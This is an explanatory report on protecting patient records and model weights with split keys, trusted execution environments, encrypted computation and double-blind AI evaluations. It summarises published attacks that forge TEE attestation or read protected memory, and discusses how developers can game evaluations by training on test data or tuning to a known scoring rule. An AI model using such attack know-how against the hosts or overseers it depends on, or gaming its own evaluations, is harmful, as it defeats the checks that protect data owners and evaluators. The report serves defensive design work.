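Two holders who pool their shares can rebuild a key on a laptop without leaving a log, so the other parties may never find out. Because this is so hard to detect, contractual penalties are a weak deterrent, and it is better to make raw shares difficult to extract. If each holder keeps its share in an HSM that never exports it, dishonest holders have to use the device, which at least leaves a record.

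Employees of the Privacy Sandbox coordinators needed a colleague's approval to change the system through Amazon's administrative console. The ministry's trustee should have the same rule to guard against a lone insider. The rule wouldn't help if the trustee's management decided to cooperate with the host, so the ministry should also find out how much of the trustee's income comes from the host.

A court with authority over the trustee may order it to hand over its share, approve a particular request or refuse every request. In some countries, the court can also forbid the trustee to tell anyone. The effect of such an order depends on which shares are needed to use the key. If decrypting the patient records always requires the ministry's own share, an order to the trustee isn't enough to decrypt them, even if it is secret, because someone would still have to ask the ministry.

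The fine-tuned weights are more exposed under a 2-of-3 rule. If the trustee and the developer were in the same country, one court could compel both to contribute their shares and decrypt the weights without the ministry. A trustee in the ministry's country would avoid that, but the developer would have good reason to object, because the ministry's government can change the law. The host's country is also a poor choice, since the host has the encrypted files. A country where none of the three is based therefore seems best, although the trustee's parent company or cloud supplier may still answer to a court elsewhere.

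Each co-holder added in another country makes it harder for any one government to read the data, but also gives one more government the power to stop the service. For hospital software, a government order to withhold a share could do more harm than an order to disclose it.

Trustees must also be able to recognise a genuine order. Abelson and colleagues warn that criminals can forge identity papers, and that a thief with an official's signing key could produce convincing electronic requests for many other keys. Unlike a national system, a trustee with a handful of clients can call the court back on a number it already has, take legal advice, wait a few days and tell the owners unless the law forbids it.

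### Choosing the trustee

The ministry and the developer could put these questions to any candidate:

- Who owns it, who pays it, and what else does it sell to the other parties?
- Which countries' courts can give orders to it, its parent company and its suppliers?
- Does it run different software from the other holders, in a different cloud?
- Could it or its owner gain from reading the records or the weights?
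- How much will it pay if it releases a key wrongly, and does it have the money or the insurance?
- Who inspects its daily operation, and may its clients read the findings?
- Who takes over its share if it closes, changes owner or drops the service?

Accenture would have done well on the question about ownership but less well on the one about cloud suppliers. Google would have done badly as a coordinator on the question about gain, because it has an advertising business.

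A trustee's fee is likely to be tiny compared with the value of a leading model. A small firm could sign a contract accepting unlimited liability and then go bankrupt after its first serious mistake, so an insured sum that the trustee can pay is worth more than a larger promise.

Abelson and colleagues warn that a recovery agent may relax its security, go bankrupt or be sold to a client's competitor, and still be able to decrypt. The contract should let the ministry and the developer move the key before a sale goes through. They would also have to refresh the shares, as they would when any trustee leaves, or change the key.

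| Candidate | Main attraction | Main weakness | Able to pay for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial custodian | Staff on duty at all hours, clear contract | Change of owner or business plan | Yes, if insured |
| Regulator | Permanent, used to confidential data | Part of one party's government | Depends on national law |
| Neutral state | Outside the parties' jurisdictions | May yield to diplomatic pressure | Hard to enforce in court |
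| Non-profit | No shareholders who profit from the data | Few staff, reliance on donors | Rarely |
| Consortium vote | No single member decides | Slow, and members may share interests | Only if members agree to |

A commercial custodian looks like the best co-holder, because somebody has to check attestation evidence whenever a machine restarts, including at night. Clients can reduce the risk from the custodian's sale or closure by naming a successor in the contract.

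A health-data regulator knows the subject and can't be bought by a competitor. But a regulator in the ministry's country is part of the same government, so the developer might not accept it. It may also have to investigate the project, which would be difficult if it had approved the data's release. The regulator would be more useful as an auditor of whoever holds the share.

A neutral state makes sense mainly when the parties are governments. Some countries already keep official data abroad under treaties, in "data embassies". For one ministry and one company, negotiating with a third government is probably too slow. The ministry would also have trouble suing a foreign state if it was unhappy with the service.

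Some non-profits, such as a university foundation with an endowment, could be good escrow agents because the job requires little daily work. But well-meaning experts can still lose keys, as one of the IACR's own election trustees did. The parties should also check who funds the organisation, since a large donation from the host would raise the same doubts as a large contract.

In a consortium of, for example, five hospitals and universities, any three could approve a release. This protects against one corrupt or careless member, but only if each member has its own share and uses it on its own systems. If the members vote and a single administrator then releases the key, they are all trusting that administrator. Voting also takes time, so it is much better suited to rare decisions, such as whether the developer has abandoned the model, than to approving a machine that has just restarted.

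The ministry and the developer could therefore give the two roles to different bodies. A commercial custodian in a fourth country could be the co-holder for the patient records, where the ministry's share is always required, or the key-release authority in NVIDIA's design. A foundation or a small consortium could be the escrow agent for the fine-tuned weights. Before accepting the fourth party's offer, they should ask which of these jobs it is offering to do.

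## What protection remains if the secure hardware is broken?

However the parties split the data key, a TEE must have the whole key before an AI model can use the patient records. Each holder checks attestation evidence before sending its share, and all of that evidence relies on signing keys that one chip maker certifies. If the host can forge the evidence, every holder's check will pass, and they will all send their shares to a machine that the host can read.

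Adding key holders doesn't protect against broken secure hardware, just as it doesn't protect against a flaw in software they all share. Under the rule "the ministry and any two of three trustees", a 1% yearly chance of forged attestation would raise the yearly risk from about 0.036% to about 1.04%.

An attacker can also break into a genuine TEE and read the keys in its memory. This exposes only what that machine holds, whereas a forger may be able to pass off many ordinary machines as protected ones.

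### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have done both. They targeted Intel's TDX, AMD's equivalent (SEV-SNP), and Intel's older SGX, which protects only part of a program. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

| Attack | Products | Access and cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | SGX with DDR4 | Physical access, under $1,000 | A signing key that forges attestation |
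| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access, under €50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| Attack on EPYC Milan, May 2026 | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | Software only | The root secret behind the chip's attestation keys |
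| DDRop, September 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host's software, $159 in parts | Private memory and forged attestation on TDX |
| Mior, November 2026 | SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | Private memory and forged attestation |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | A disk-encryption key from a test machine |

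The TEE.fail attack did the most damage to attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine with the highest trust rating, and could then sign evidence for machines with no protection. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, but a dishonest host already controls the kernel.

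The same team passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads on an unprotected GPU, by presenting evidence from another computer's GPU. A GPU that never processes the patient records could therefore satisfy the line "gpu_protection = on" in the ministry's policy A.

Chuang and colleagues also extracted a blockchain network's master key from a genuine TEE without forging anything. Every validator in that network shared the key, so one broken machine exposed the whole network's secrets. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues more generally that having more operators run the same calculation makes a wrong answer easier to catch but gives attackers more places to steal a secret they all hold.

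According to the essay, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the device costs less than 50 euros.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) made such attacks cheaper and harder to notice on current servers. It showed that an attacker could start a virtual machine containing any backdoor and obtain a valid report describing it as an approved one. A key-release service would then send the data key to the backdoored machine. TDX's optional, stronger integrity mode protects other customers' machines from tampering, but it doesn't stop this forgery.

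De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker might get physical access: insiders at the data centre, tampering during delivery, and compulsion by law enforcement or a government. All three are open to the ministry's host, because it employs the technicians, receives the deliveries and answers to its own government.

Some attacks don't require opening the server. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the Mior team read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they made a malicious machine's attestation describe a harmless one. They tested only one recent AMD processor and think two older generations may also be vulnerable. The Skyfall result is weaker evidence of a practical attack because the researchers altered the test machine to pause while handling the key. They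 say a real attacker could reach the same moment by other means.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on EPYC Milan that goes further, extracting the root secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys, again using only software. The ministry could leave Milan off its list of approved processors, but it had no reason to do so until somebody published the flaw.

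### The makers' replies

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its earlier position that physical attacks like TEE.fail are out of scope. Intel (2025) says it won't issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) for WireTap or Battering RAM, but it recommends a stronger memory mode, available on recent processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

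These machines may stay vulnerable for as long as they are in service. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

The researchers told NVIDIA about TEE.fail in June 2025, and the company acknowledged it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. NVIDIA's reference design excludes physical attacks, so the ministry couldn't rely on it against a host that opens its own servers.

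AMD did respond to the attacks that need only software, or software and a plug-in device. The Hacker News reports fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated 12 August. AMD planned to send the full firmware packages to server makers in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. The host then has to install them, so the ministry's key-release policy should refuse keys to any AMD machine that lacks them, even if this delays the project.

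The makers have been consistent about these limits, and Intel can point to a 2021 paper that described them. But many customers buy TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, and Chuang and colleagues advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". For the ministry, that would mean trusting the operator, the party it most wanted to keep out.

The Ritual engineer's essay quotes a more modest case for the technology from Dionna Glaze, who used to work on it at Google. Glaze argues that no security layer has ever been unbreakable, and that the technology's purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to compel a provider to disclose customer data. A large cloud company could also lose a multi-billion-dollar business if one whistleblower revealed that it had stolen from customers. This is a reasonable basis for trusting such a company with moderately sensitive data, but a much weaker one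 when the host is a smaller foreign firm whose own government wants the records.

### Which defences prevent loss, and which only limit or reveal it?

| Defence | Against an outsider with a broken machine elsewhere | Against the host |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the machine's location and owner | Prevents loss | Little effect |
| Two makers' hardware | Prevents loss if the attacker can break only one and needs both | The same |
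| Short-lived keys | Limits loss | Limits loss |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | No effect | Reveals tampering |
| Less data under each key | Limits loss | Limits loss |

#### Checking where the machine is and who owns it

Ordinary attestation identifies the chip's maker and the software, but often not the building the machine is in. For example, Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, anyone could run that firmware in a basement and produce TDX evidence that looks exactly like Google's. When the essay was written, Microsoft's Azure did sign a statement that a machine was in its cloud.

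The missing check also matters for connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying evidence to an encrypted connection and found that none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. Li and colleagues' two-sided release, described earlier, stops the host from substituting an ordinary machine, but a compromised TEE could probably still pass its test.

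Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simple remedy. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier. The key-release service then adds two conditions to its usual check:

```
release = ordinary attestation is valid
      AND chip ID in the evidence = chip ID on the certificate
      AND the organisation has not revoked the certificate
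```

An attacker with a stolen attestation key still can't pass the extra check, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. The check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. AMD and Intel have similar schemes, but AMD's is mainly for cloud companies and Intel's covers only Intel processors. Other proposals use a separate security chip, which adds about 300 to 550 milliseconds.

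Sakurai's design assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the host signs the certificates, it is vouching for its own machines. The trustee could sign them instead, after its own engineer has inspected each server, and could revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. This would keep the keys from going to an unknown machine, but the approved machines would still be in the host's building, where the host could physically reach them.

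#### Requiring two makers' hardware

A second maker can make things better or worse, depending on the rule. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of breaking either maker's hardware, and the two events are independent:

```
either maker's hardware is enough:  1 - 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%
the attacker must break both:       0.02 × 0.02     = 0.04%
```

A policy that accepts Intel or AMD machines falls under the first line. So does a model that runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, because both handle the unencrypted data. Intel offers a service that checks both chips in a single procedure (Intel, 2026). This is convenient and closes some gaps, but an attacker still needs to break only one of the two.

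A second line of hardware adds protection only if the parties divide the secret so that neither machine ever has all of it. They can easily do this while the key is stored, by keeping one share on Intel hardware and the other on AMD hardware. But once a single TEE assembles the key to run the model, an attacker has to break only that TEE to get it.

It is also doubtful that Intel and AMD protections would fail independently. Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both companies' products. Both companies are also American, and Sakurai notes that the maker of a TEE knows its attestation key or the secret behind it. The Ritual engineer's essay describes a scenario, labelled speculative, in which the US government secretly compels a chip maker to give up signing keys and a cloud company to use them. There is no sign that this has happened. Still, a ministry worried about US access would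 gain little protection from using both Intel and AMD.

#### Short-lived keys

A stolen key can decrypt anything encrypted with it, even after the key expires. Short-lived keys therefore help only if new data gets new keys. They work well for prompts and answers, because forward secrecy already requires a new key for each conversation. They don't work well for the stored patient records, because a thief with the data key and a copy of the files can still read them next year. They don't work well for the model weights either, because a stolen copy stays valuable as long as the model does.

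Stolen attestation keys keep working until somebody discovers the theft and revokes them. On Intel machines, a factory reset generates a new machine identity, so an owner's earlier endorsements no longer match it. Resetting a server before it joins the project would also guard against keys stolen from it earlier.

#### Tamper-evident enclosures

Seals, cameras and sensors on a server rack reveal that someone has opened it. They are useful against the DDRop attack, which may leave no trace in software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers could copy a protected machine's memory and restore its original state, leaving no sign of tampering. Earlier attacks on DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which was easier to detect.

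The trustee's engineer would have to look inside each server before sealing it, in case someone had planted a device during delivery. Someone other than the host's staff would also have to check the seals. An alarm that cuts the server's power and blocks further key releases could prevent some losses, but only if it does so before the attacker gets the key.

Chips may eventually offer more protection. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon, but the chip pictured is a Versal Gen 2, not one of the EPYC server processors that run SEV-SNP.

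#### Less data under each key

Suppose the ministry divides its 4 terabytes of records into 1,000 batches with separate keys, and the co-holders release at most 20 of those keys a day. The loss then depends on how quickly someone notices the break:

```
batches exposed = 20 per day × days until discovery

after 7 days:    140 batches   (14%)
after 50 days:   1,000 batches (all of them)
```

Weekly seal inspections would keep the loss to about 14%, provided the inspector recognised the tampering. Either the inspections or the limit alone would be much weaker. The limit works for a hospital service that looks up one patient at a time, but not for fine-tuning, which needs all the records over a fairly short period.

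Releasing keys only as data is needed doesn't help the developer much. A model needs practically all its weights to answer a single question, so the trusted execution environment (TEE) must have the keys to the whole model from the start. If the hardware is broken, patient records can therefore be better protected than the weights.

### Calculating on encrypted data

None of these defences protects data inside a TEE that the host has already broken. Homomorphic encryption avoids the problem by letting a computer calculate on ciphertext without decrypting it. A host that opened its servers and read all their memory would find only encrypted data.

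A toy example shows how this is possible. The ministry has two secret numbers, 12 and 30, and a small model multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2 and adds the results. The ministry hides each number by adding a random mask. Numbers wrap around at 100:

```
ministry encrypts:  12 + 58 = 70      30 + 77 = 107 = 7

host calculates:    3 × 70 + 2 × 7    = 224 = 24
mask on the answer: 3 × 58 + 2 × 77   = 328 = 28

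ministry decrypts:  24 - 28 = -4 = 96
correct answer:     3 × 12 + 2 × 30   = 96
```

The host sees only 70, 7 and 24, and can learn nothing about the secret numbers from them. AI models consist largely of weighted sums like this one. In the toy scheme, the ministry has to know the weights, 3 and 2, to work out the final mask. Real schemes don't require this. They can also multiply two encrypted numbers, and one secret key decrypts all the results.

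Besides a public key and a secret key, real schemes need an evaluation key, which the host uses to calculate. In *Challenges with handling keys for secure AI*, published in an International Telecommunication Union journal, IBM researchers Bitar, Boland and Drucker (2025) warn that evaluation keys often contain an encrypted form of the secret key. There is no known way to extract it, but the damage could be devastating if someone found one, so the parties should still control who gets the evaluation key. Evaluation keys can also take up several gigabytes, which makes them awkward to store and send.

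Standards are another obstacle. Bitar and colleagues pointed out that NIST guidance requires approved algorithms, but that NIST had not approved any for homomorphic encryption. A government body such as the ministry might need an exemption to use homomorphic encryption.

### Why the user and the model owner may need a third party

Deciding who holds the secret key is easy if only the user has data to protect. The ministry encrypts its prompt, the server runs an ordinary unencrypted model on the encrypted prompt, and the ministry decrypts the answer with its key. But whoever operates the server can read the weights, so the developer would not accept this arrangement on the host's machines. If the developer had enough hardware, it could run the model on its own servers instead, and the ministry's data would still be safe.

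If the developer encrypts its model, the difficulty moves to the answer. Bitar and colleagues describe a model owner who sends an encrypted model to another organisation, which runs it on its own data. The answer comes out encrypted under the model owner's key:

- If the model owner gives the user the secret key, the user can decrypt the whole model.
- If the model owner decrypts the answer, it learns what the answer says about the user's data.

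They conclude that a third party must control decryption. The ministry's trustee could do this. To keep the trustee from learning the answer, the ministry could add a secret number, called a mask, to the encrypted answer before sending it. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 99 + 1 gives 0. If the answer is 96 and the mask is 31, the trustee decrypts 27 and returns it, and the ministry subtracts 31 to get 96.

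A dishonest user could trick the service into decrypting part of the model by submitting it in place of an answer. Bitar and colleagues say that checking for this is still a challenge. The mask makes it harder, because a masked weight and a masked diagnosis both look like random numbers to the trustee. The trustee could limit the number of decryptions, since a large model has billions of weights and an answer is short. Repeating the calculation on the same ciphertexts and comparing the results would be a better check, but it would double the already large amount of computation.

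Bitar and colleagues suggest running the decryption service in a TEE, which makes protection depend on secure hardware again. But the machine with the secret key can be in the trustee's building, which is an important improvement because the host no longer has physical access to it.

Threshold decryption can also divide the trustee's power. The ministry, the developer and the trustee would jointly create the homomorphic key, and each would keep a share. The host would compute on encrypted records and weights, and each of the three parties would then partially decrypt the answer. If the developer and the trustee sent their partial decryptions to the ministry, only the ministry would see the answer.

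The parties would approve each result separately, whereas in attested release they approve a machine that can then decrypt everything encrypted under the key. The host would gain nothing from a forged attestation. But each holder would still need to check that the ciphertext was the agreed result, and a holder that stopped responding could block every answer.

### Cerium: an eight-billion-parameter model on encrypted prompts

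Computational overhead has kept homomorphic encryption out of most AI systems. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) estimate in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation add overhead by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They consider both impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters.

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap. The system, first released in December 2025, runs calculations on encrypted data using ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. A programmer describes the model in a special language, and a compiler turns this into efficient GPU code. Another part of the system schedules the work and moves data between the GPUs and main memory.

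Memory was the largest obstacle. Homomorphic calculation requires the server to convert even unencrypted weights into a much larger form. Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, would have needed 112 terabytes. Cerium uses repeated patterns in the converted weights to losslessly compress them by a factor of about 100, reducing the total to roughly one terabyte.

| Model | Task | Time |
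|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, a small language model | One complete run | 8.8 seconds |
| Llama3-8B | Read the prompt and produce the first token | 43 seconds |

A token is a word or part of a word, so a full answer from Llama3-8B would take longer than 43 seconds. Li and colleagues' largest model, which also has eight billion parameters, took 11 seconds on average to answer a whole request inside a TEE with no GPU. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different, but the TEE was clearly faster even on much slower hardware.

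The BERT-Base result is more immediately useful. If the ministry wanted a small model to flag possible drug interactions in patients' notes, at one run per patient, one such system would take about a day to process 10,000 patients and over three months to process a million. That speed might be acceptable for a yearly screening programme with several systems, but not for a chatbot doctors use during appointments.

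Cerium's security model also has limits that matter for the ministry:

- The server has the weights in plaintext, so the system protects the prompt but not the model.
- Both parties must follow the agreed procedure, although either may try to learn what it can from the data it sees.
- The server can see the size of the prompt, the number of tokens in the answer and which model is running.
- Nothing proves that the server did the calculation correctly.

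The last limit is serious in medicine because a dishonest host that couldn't read the patient's notes could still return a wrong answer, and the ministry might not notice. A TEE is meant to show which program ran, so the ministry could use both protections by running the encrypted calculation inside an attested machine. If the host then broke the TEE, it could alter answers and read the weights, but it still couldn't read the records.

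### Splitting the calculation between several computers

Secure multi-party computation also keeps the data hidden during the calculation, but it relies on several computers that don't share what they know. The ministry divides each number into random shares and sends one share to each computer. With the same numbers and weights as before, again wrapping around at 100:

```
              computer A                 computer B
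12 =          70               +         42
30 =          55               +         75

3 × first + 2 × second:
              320 = 20                   276 = 76

answer:       20 + 76 = 96
```

Neither computer learns anything about 12 or 30 from its own shares. Both know the weights in this example. If the developer's weights are secret too, the computers have to multiply shared values by shared values, which requires them to exchange messages throughout the calculation. A large model needs an enormous number of multiplications, so the network between the computers can slow the calculation down.

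There is no single secret key to steal, but the operators of A and B can reconstruct all the data if they pool their shares. Putting both computers in the host's data centre would therefore be pointless. The ministry could run one and the trustee the other, but both would then have to pay for hardware, which the ministry hoped to avoid by hiring a host.

With multi-party computation, using hardware from a second maker can also add protection. If computer A is an Intel TEE in one company's building and computer B is an AMD TEE in another's, an attacker who breaks only one of them gets random numbers. The Ritual engineer's essay recommends splitting the data this way when a government might compel one operator to cooperate. It also warns of delays and heavy network traffic, particularly between distant countries. The ministry could reserve this arrangement for small calculations on its most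 sensitive records, such as counting patients with a particular genetic condition, and run the developer's large model in a TEE with strict limits on how many records the model can open.

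## How can a model developer and an evaluator test together without revealing their secrets?

The ministry will want to test a model before letting it advise on real patients. Suppose its doctors have written 2,000 clinical questions, with correct answers, and kept them secret. If the developer saw them, it could train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then mean little. Some questions may also be dangerous in themselves, such as those that check whether the model will explain how to poison a patient undetected. The ministry, as the evaluator, therefore has to protect its exam, while the developer, as before, won't hand over its weights.

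Usually the evaluator reveals its questions. It sends them through the developer's API, the online interface through which customers use a model, and the developer can read them. The developer may promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator can't check. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights in order to keep a test secret. They also explain that promises may not be enough, because by their reading of a 2024 study, roughly half of the 31 models it covered showed strong evidence of having been trained on test data.

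### The argument for mutual privacy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that existing ways of testing private models mostly protect the developer, and that outside evaluation won't work well until they protect both sides. They define the problem with sets, where ∩ means the items that two sets have in common:

```
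P_dev  = what the developer hides
R_dev  = what the developer needs from the evaluator
P_eval = what the evaluator hides
R_eval = what the evaluator needs from the developer

privacy problem:         P_dev ∩ R_eval or P_eval ∩ R_dev
                         contains something
mutual privacy problem:  both contain something
```

An evaluator may want to see a model's internal calculations, its training data, the probability it gives to each possible next word, and a version without safeguards that shows the worst the model can do. Developers have commercial reasons to hide most of this, and some of it would help people misuse the model.

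The second overlap is less obvious because a developer doesn't need to read the questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting what it learns. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the questions.

Evaluators may also need to hide their methods, so that developers can't game the tests. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen case, in which cars used steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to recognise an official emissions test, and reduced their emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test this way, since it usually knows when a test is happening and still controls the system. A developer could also game a test if it knew how the evaluator scores it. If it learned that the ministry would count only the dangerous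 drug interactions that the model catches, it could tune the model to raise an alarm about almost every prescription.

One objection is that secrecy makes bad evaluators harder to spot. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling and suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators without publishing their tests. Another objection is that secrecy limits how much developers, who know their own models best, can help. After an audit by the evaluator now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can help by giving evaluators more access and information, and that independence may be worth some duplicated work. The ministry could keep some independence and still learn from the developer by keeping its questions secret during the test, discussing its methods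 with the developer afterwards and writing new questions for the next round.

Evaluators have had little power to insist on any of this, because developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw. That is starting to change. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law will require AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028.

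### A rehearsal with stand-ins in 2024

A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each side only what it needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues list this as one possible solution, and the ministry's trustee could be the intermediary. But the developer would probably refuse to give the trustee access to the unencrypted weights. A TEE can replace the intermediary if both sides trust the hardware.

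OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on other organisations' private data, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud, both with their protection switched on. Neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, for the institute's questions.

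Each side put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write the test program using only the mocks. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the program. The TEE received the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds for a test with five rows of data, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what to run.

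The pilot left several problems open. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer with a private model would want to hide. Larger models need many GPUs, and the timing of messages between the GPUs might reveal how the model works. Participants also found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

### The 2026 pilot with a private model

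*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that two outside organisations had tested a Google DeepMind model with questions that Google couldn't see. They used OpenMined's software, PySyft, to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that had been on general release for over a year.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model first. Its questions came from AILuminate, a safety test run by MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. MLCommons keeps some questions in reserve, and no model had processed the ones AVERI used. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private questions to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore in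 particular.

The tests ran in Google's cloud. AVERI's used a single machine with an Intel TDX processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure, which relies on the same kind of attestation check as key release:

1. One party starts the TEE and pays for it. This party can switch the TEE off but has no other special power.
2. Both parties check signed evidence about the software in the TEE.
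3. Each party uploads its secret files and its code, and may black out the parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
4. Each party reads what it can of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
5. If both approve, the TEE runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they chose beforehand.

The blacked-out part of the code could send the questions to the developer. To prevent this, a tool checks that the hidden part uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. This is possible because even a secret program consists of small, ordinary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. The evaluator can then accept the code without having read all of it.

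| Item | Who controlled it | Who was kept out |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI's questions and the model's answers | AVERI, which encrypted and decrypted them | Google |
| Singapore's questions and the model's answers | Key holder not public | Google |
| Gemini's weights | Key holder not public, presumably Google | Both evaluators |
| Key to the TEE's memory | The chip, which makes a new key at each start | Everyone |
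| Permission to run code | Both sides jointly | Neither |
| Verification of the attestation | Google's services | Neither |

The gap in the public record about the weights matters less than the gap about Singapore's questions. Google owned the weights and could already read them, so the evaluators only needed to know that the machine was running the right model. But an evaluator that doesn't hold the keys to its own questions depends on whoever does. Trask and colleagues describe no trustee or split key in either test.

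#### Results and cost

According to MINT Research, AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but because nobody published a safety score, it gives the public no new information about how safe Gemini is.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but they take that figure from NVIDIA's 2023 work on the H100 and report no measurement of their own. They consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle, but they don't say how many hours these took or what they cost. A ministry budgeting for a similar test would need those figures more than the overhead estimate.

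AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. The technical report is less independent, because half of its thirty authors are affiliated with Google, including Trask, who is also at OpenMined. But it openly describes the pilot's weaknesses, which are substantial.

#### How much AVERI had to trust Google

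Google owned the model, ran the data centre, supplied the operating system inside the TEE and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that having Google verify the attestation increases the trust placed in Google. The operating system's source code is public, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build includes a private signing key, so outsiders can't reproduce it exactly.

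The check on hidden code was also incomplete. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only public operations would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code was neither inspected nor covered by the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to get past a TEE's protection. The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 show that this is too optimistic, since a host that opens its own servers may not need the chip maker's help. Most cloud hosts have little interest in their customers' secrets, but here the host was the company whose model was being evaluated.

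Google was very unlikely to see the evaluator's test prompts by accident, and seeing them on purpose would have taken an effort that other people at the company might have noticed. I would not go as far as Isaac and colleagues, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The arrangement is still an improvement on an API, because ordinary carelessness is probably a common way for test questions to end up in training data. The ministry would start from a better position, since its host and its developer are different companies. It could also improve on the pilot by having the trustee verify the attestation.

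OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes protecting both the developer's and the evaluator's real assets as the milestone that the 2024 pilot did not reach. That is fair, but the model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fit on one GPU. The largest models need many machines, and Trask and colleagues leave encrypted clusters for future work.

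#### Making such tests routine

If lawyers and reviewers are the main expense, a standard procedure should make the next test cheaper. The US government has begun to look into this. According to NIST's March notice *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will work with OpenMined on evaluations that must keep the data, the model or the test confidential. They plan to use PySyft, and the findings will inform voluntary standards and advice, for example on measuring how much AI raises productivity. The agreement is for research, so it doesn't oblige any developer to submit a model.

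Some evaluators want much more access than a confidential test gives them. In September 2026, over 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. These evaluators would examine how a company trains and oversees its models, and what happened in any serious incident. Tests run in a TEE can't cover all of this, because some of the evidence is in people's decisions. An embedded evaluator could still use a TEE for any test questions it wants to keep secret.

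### Attestable Audits: a result that users can check

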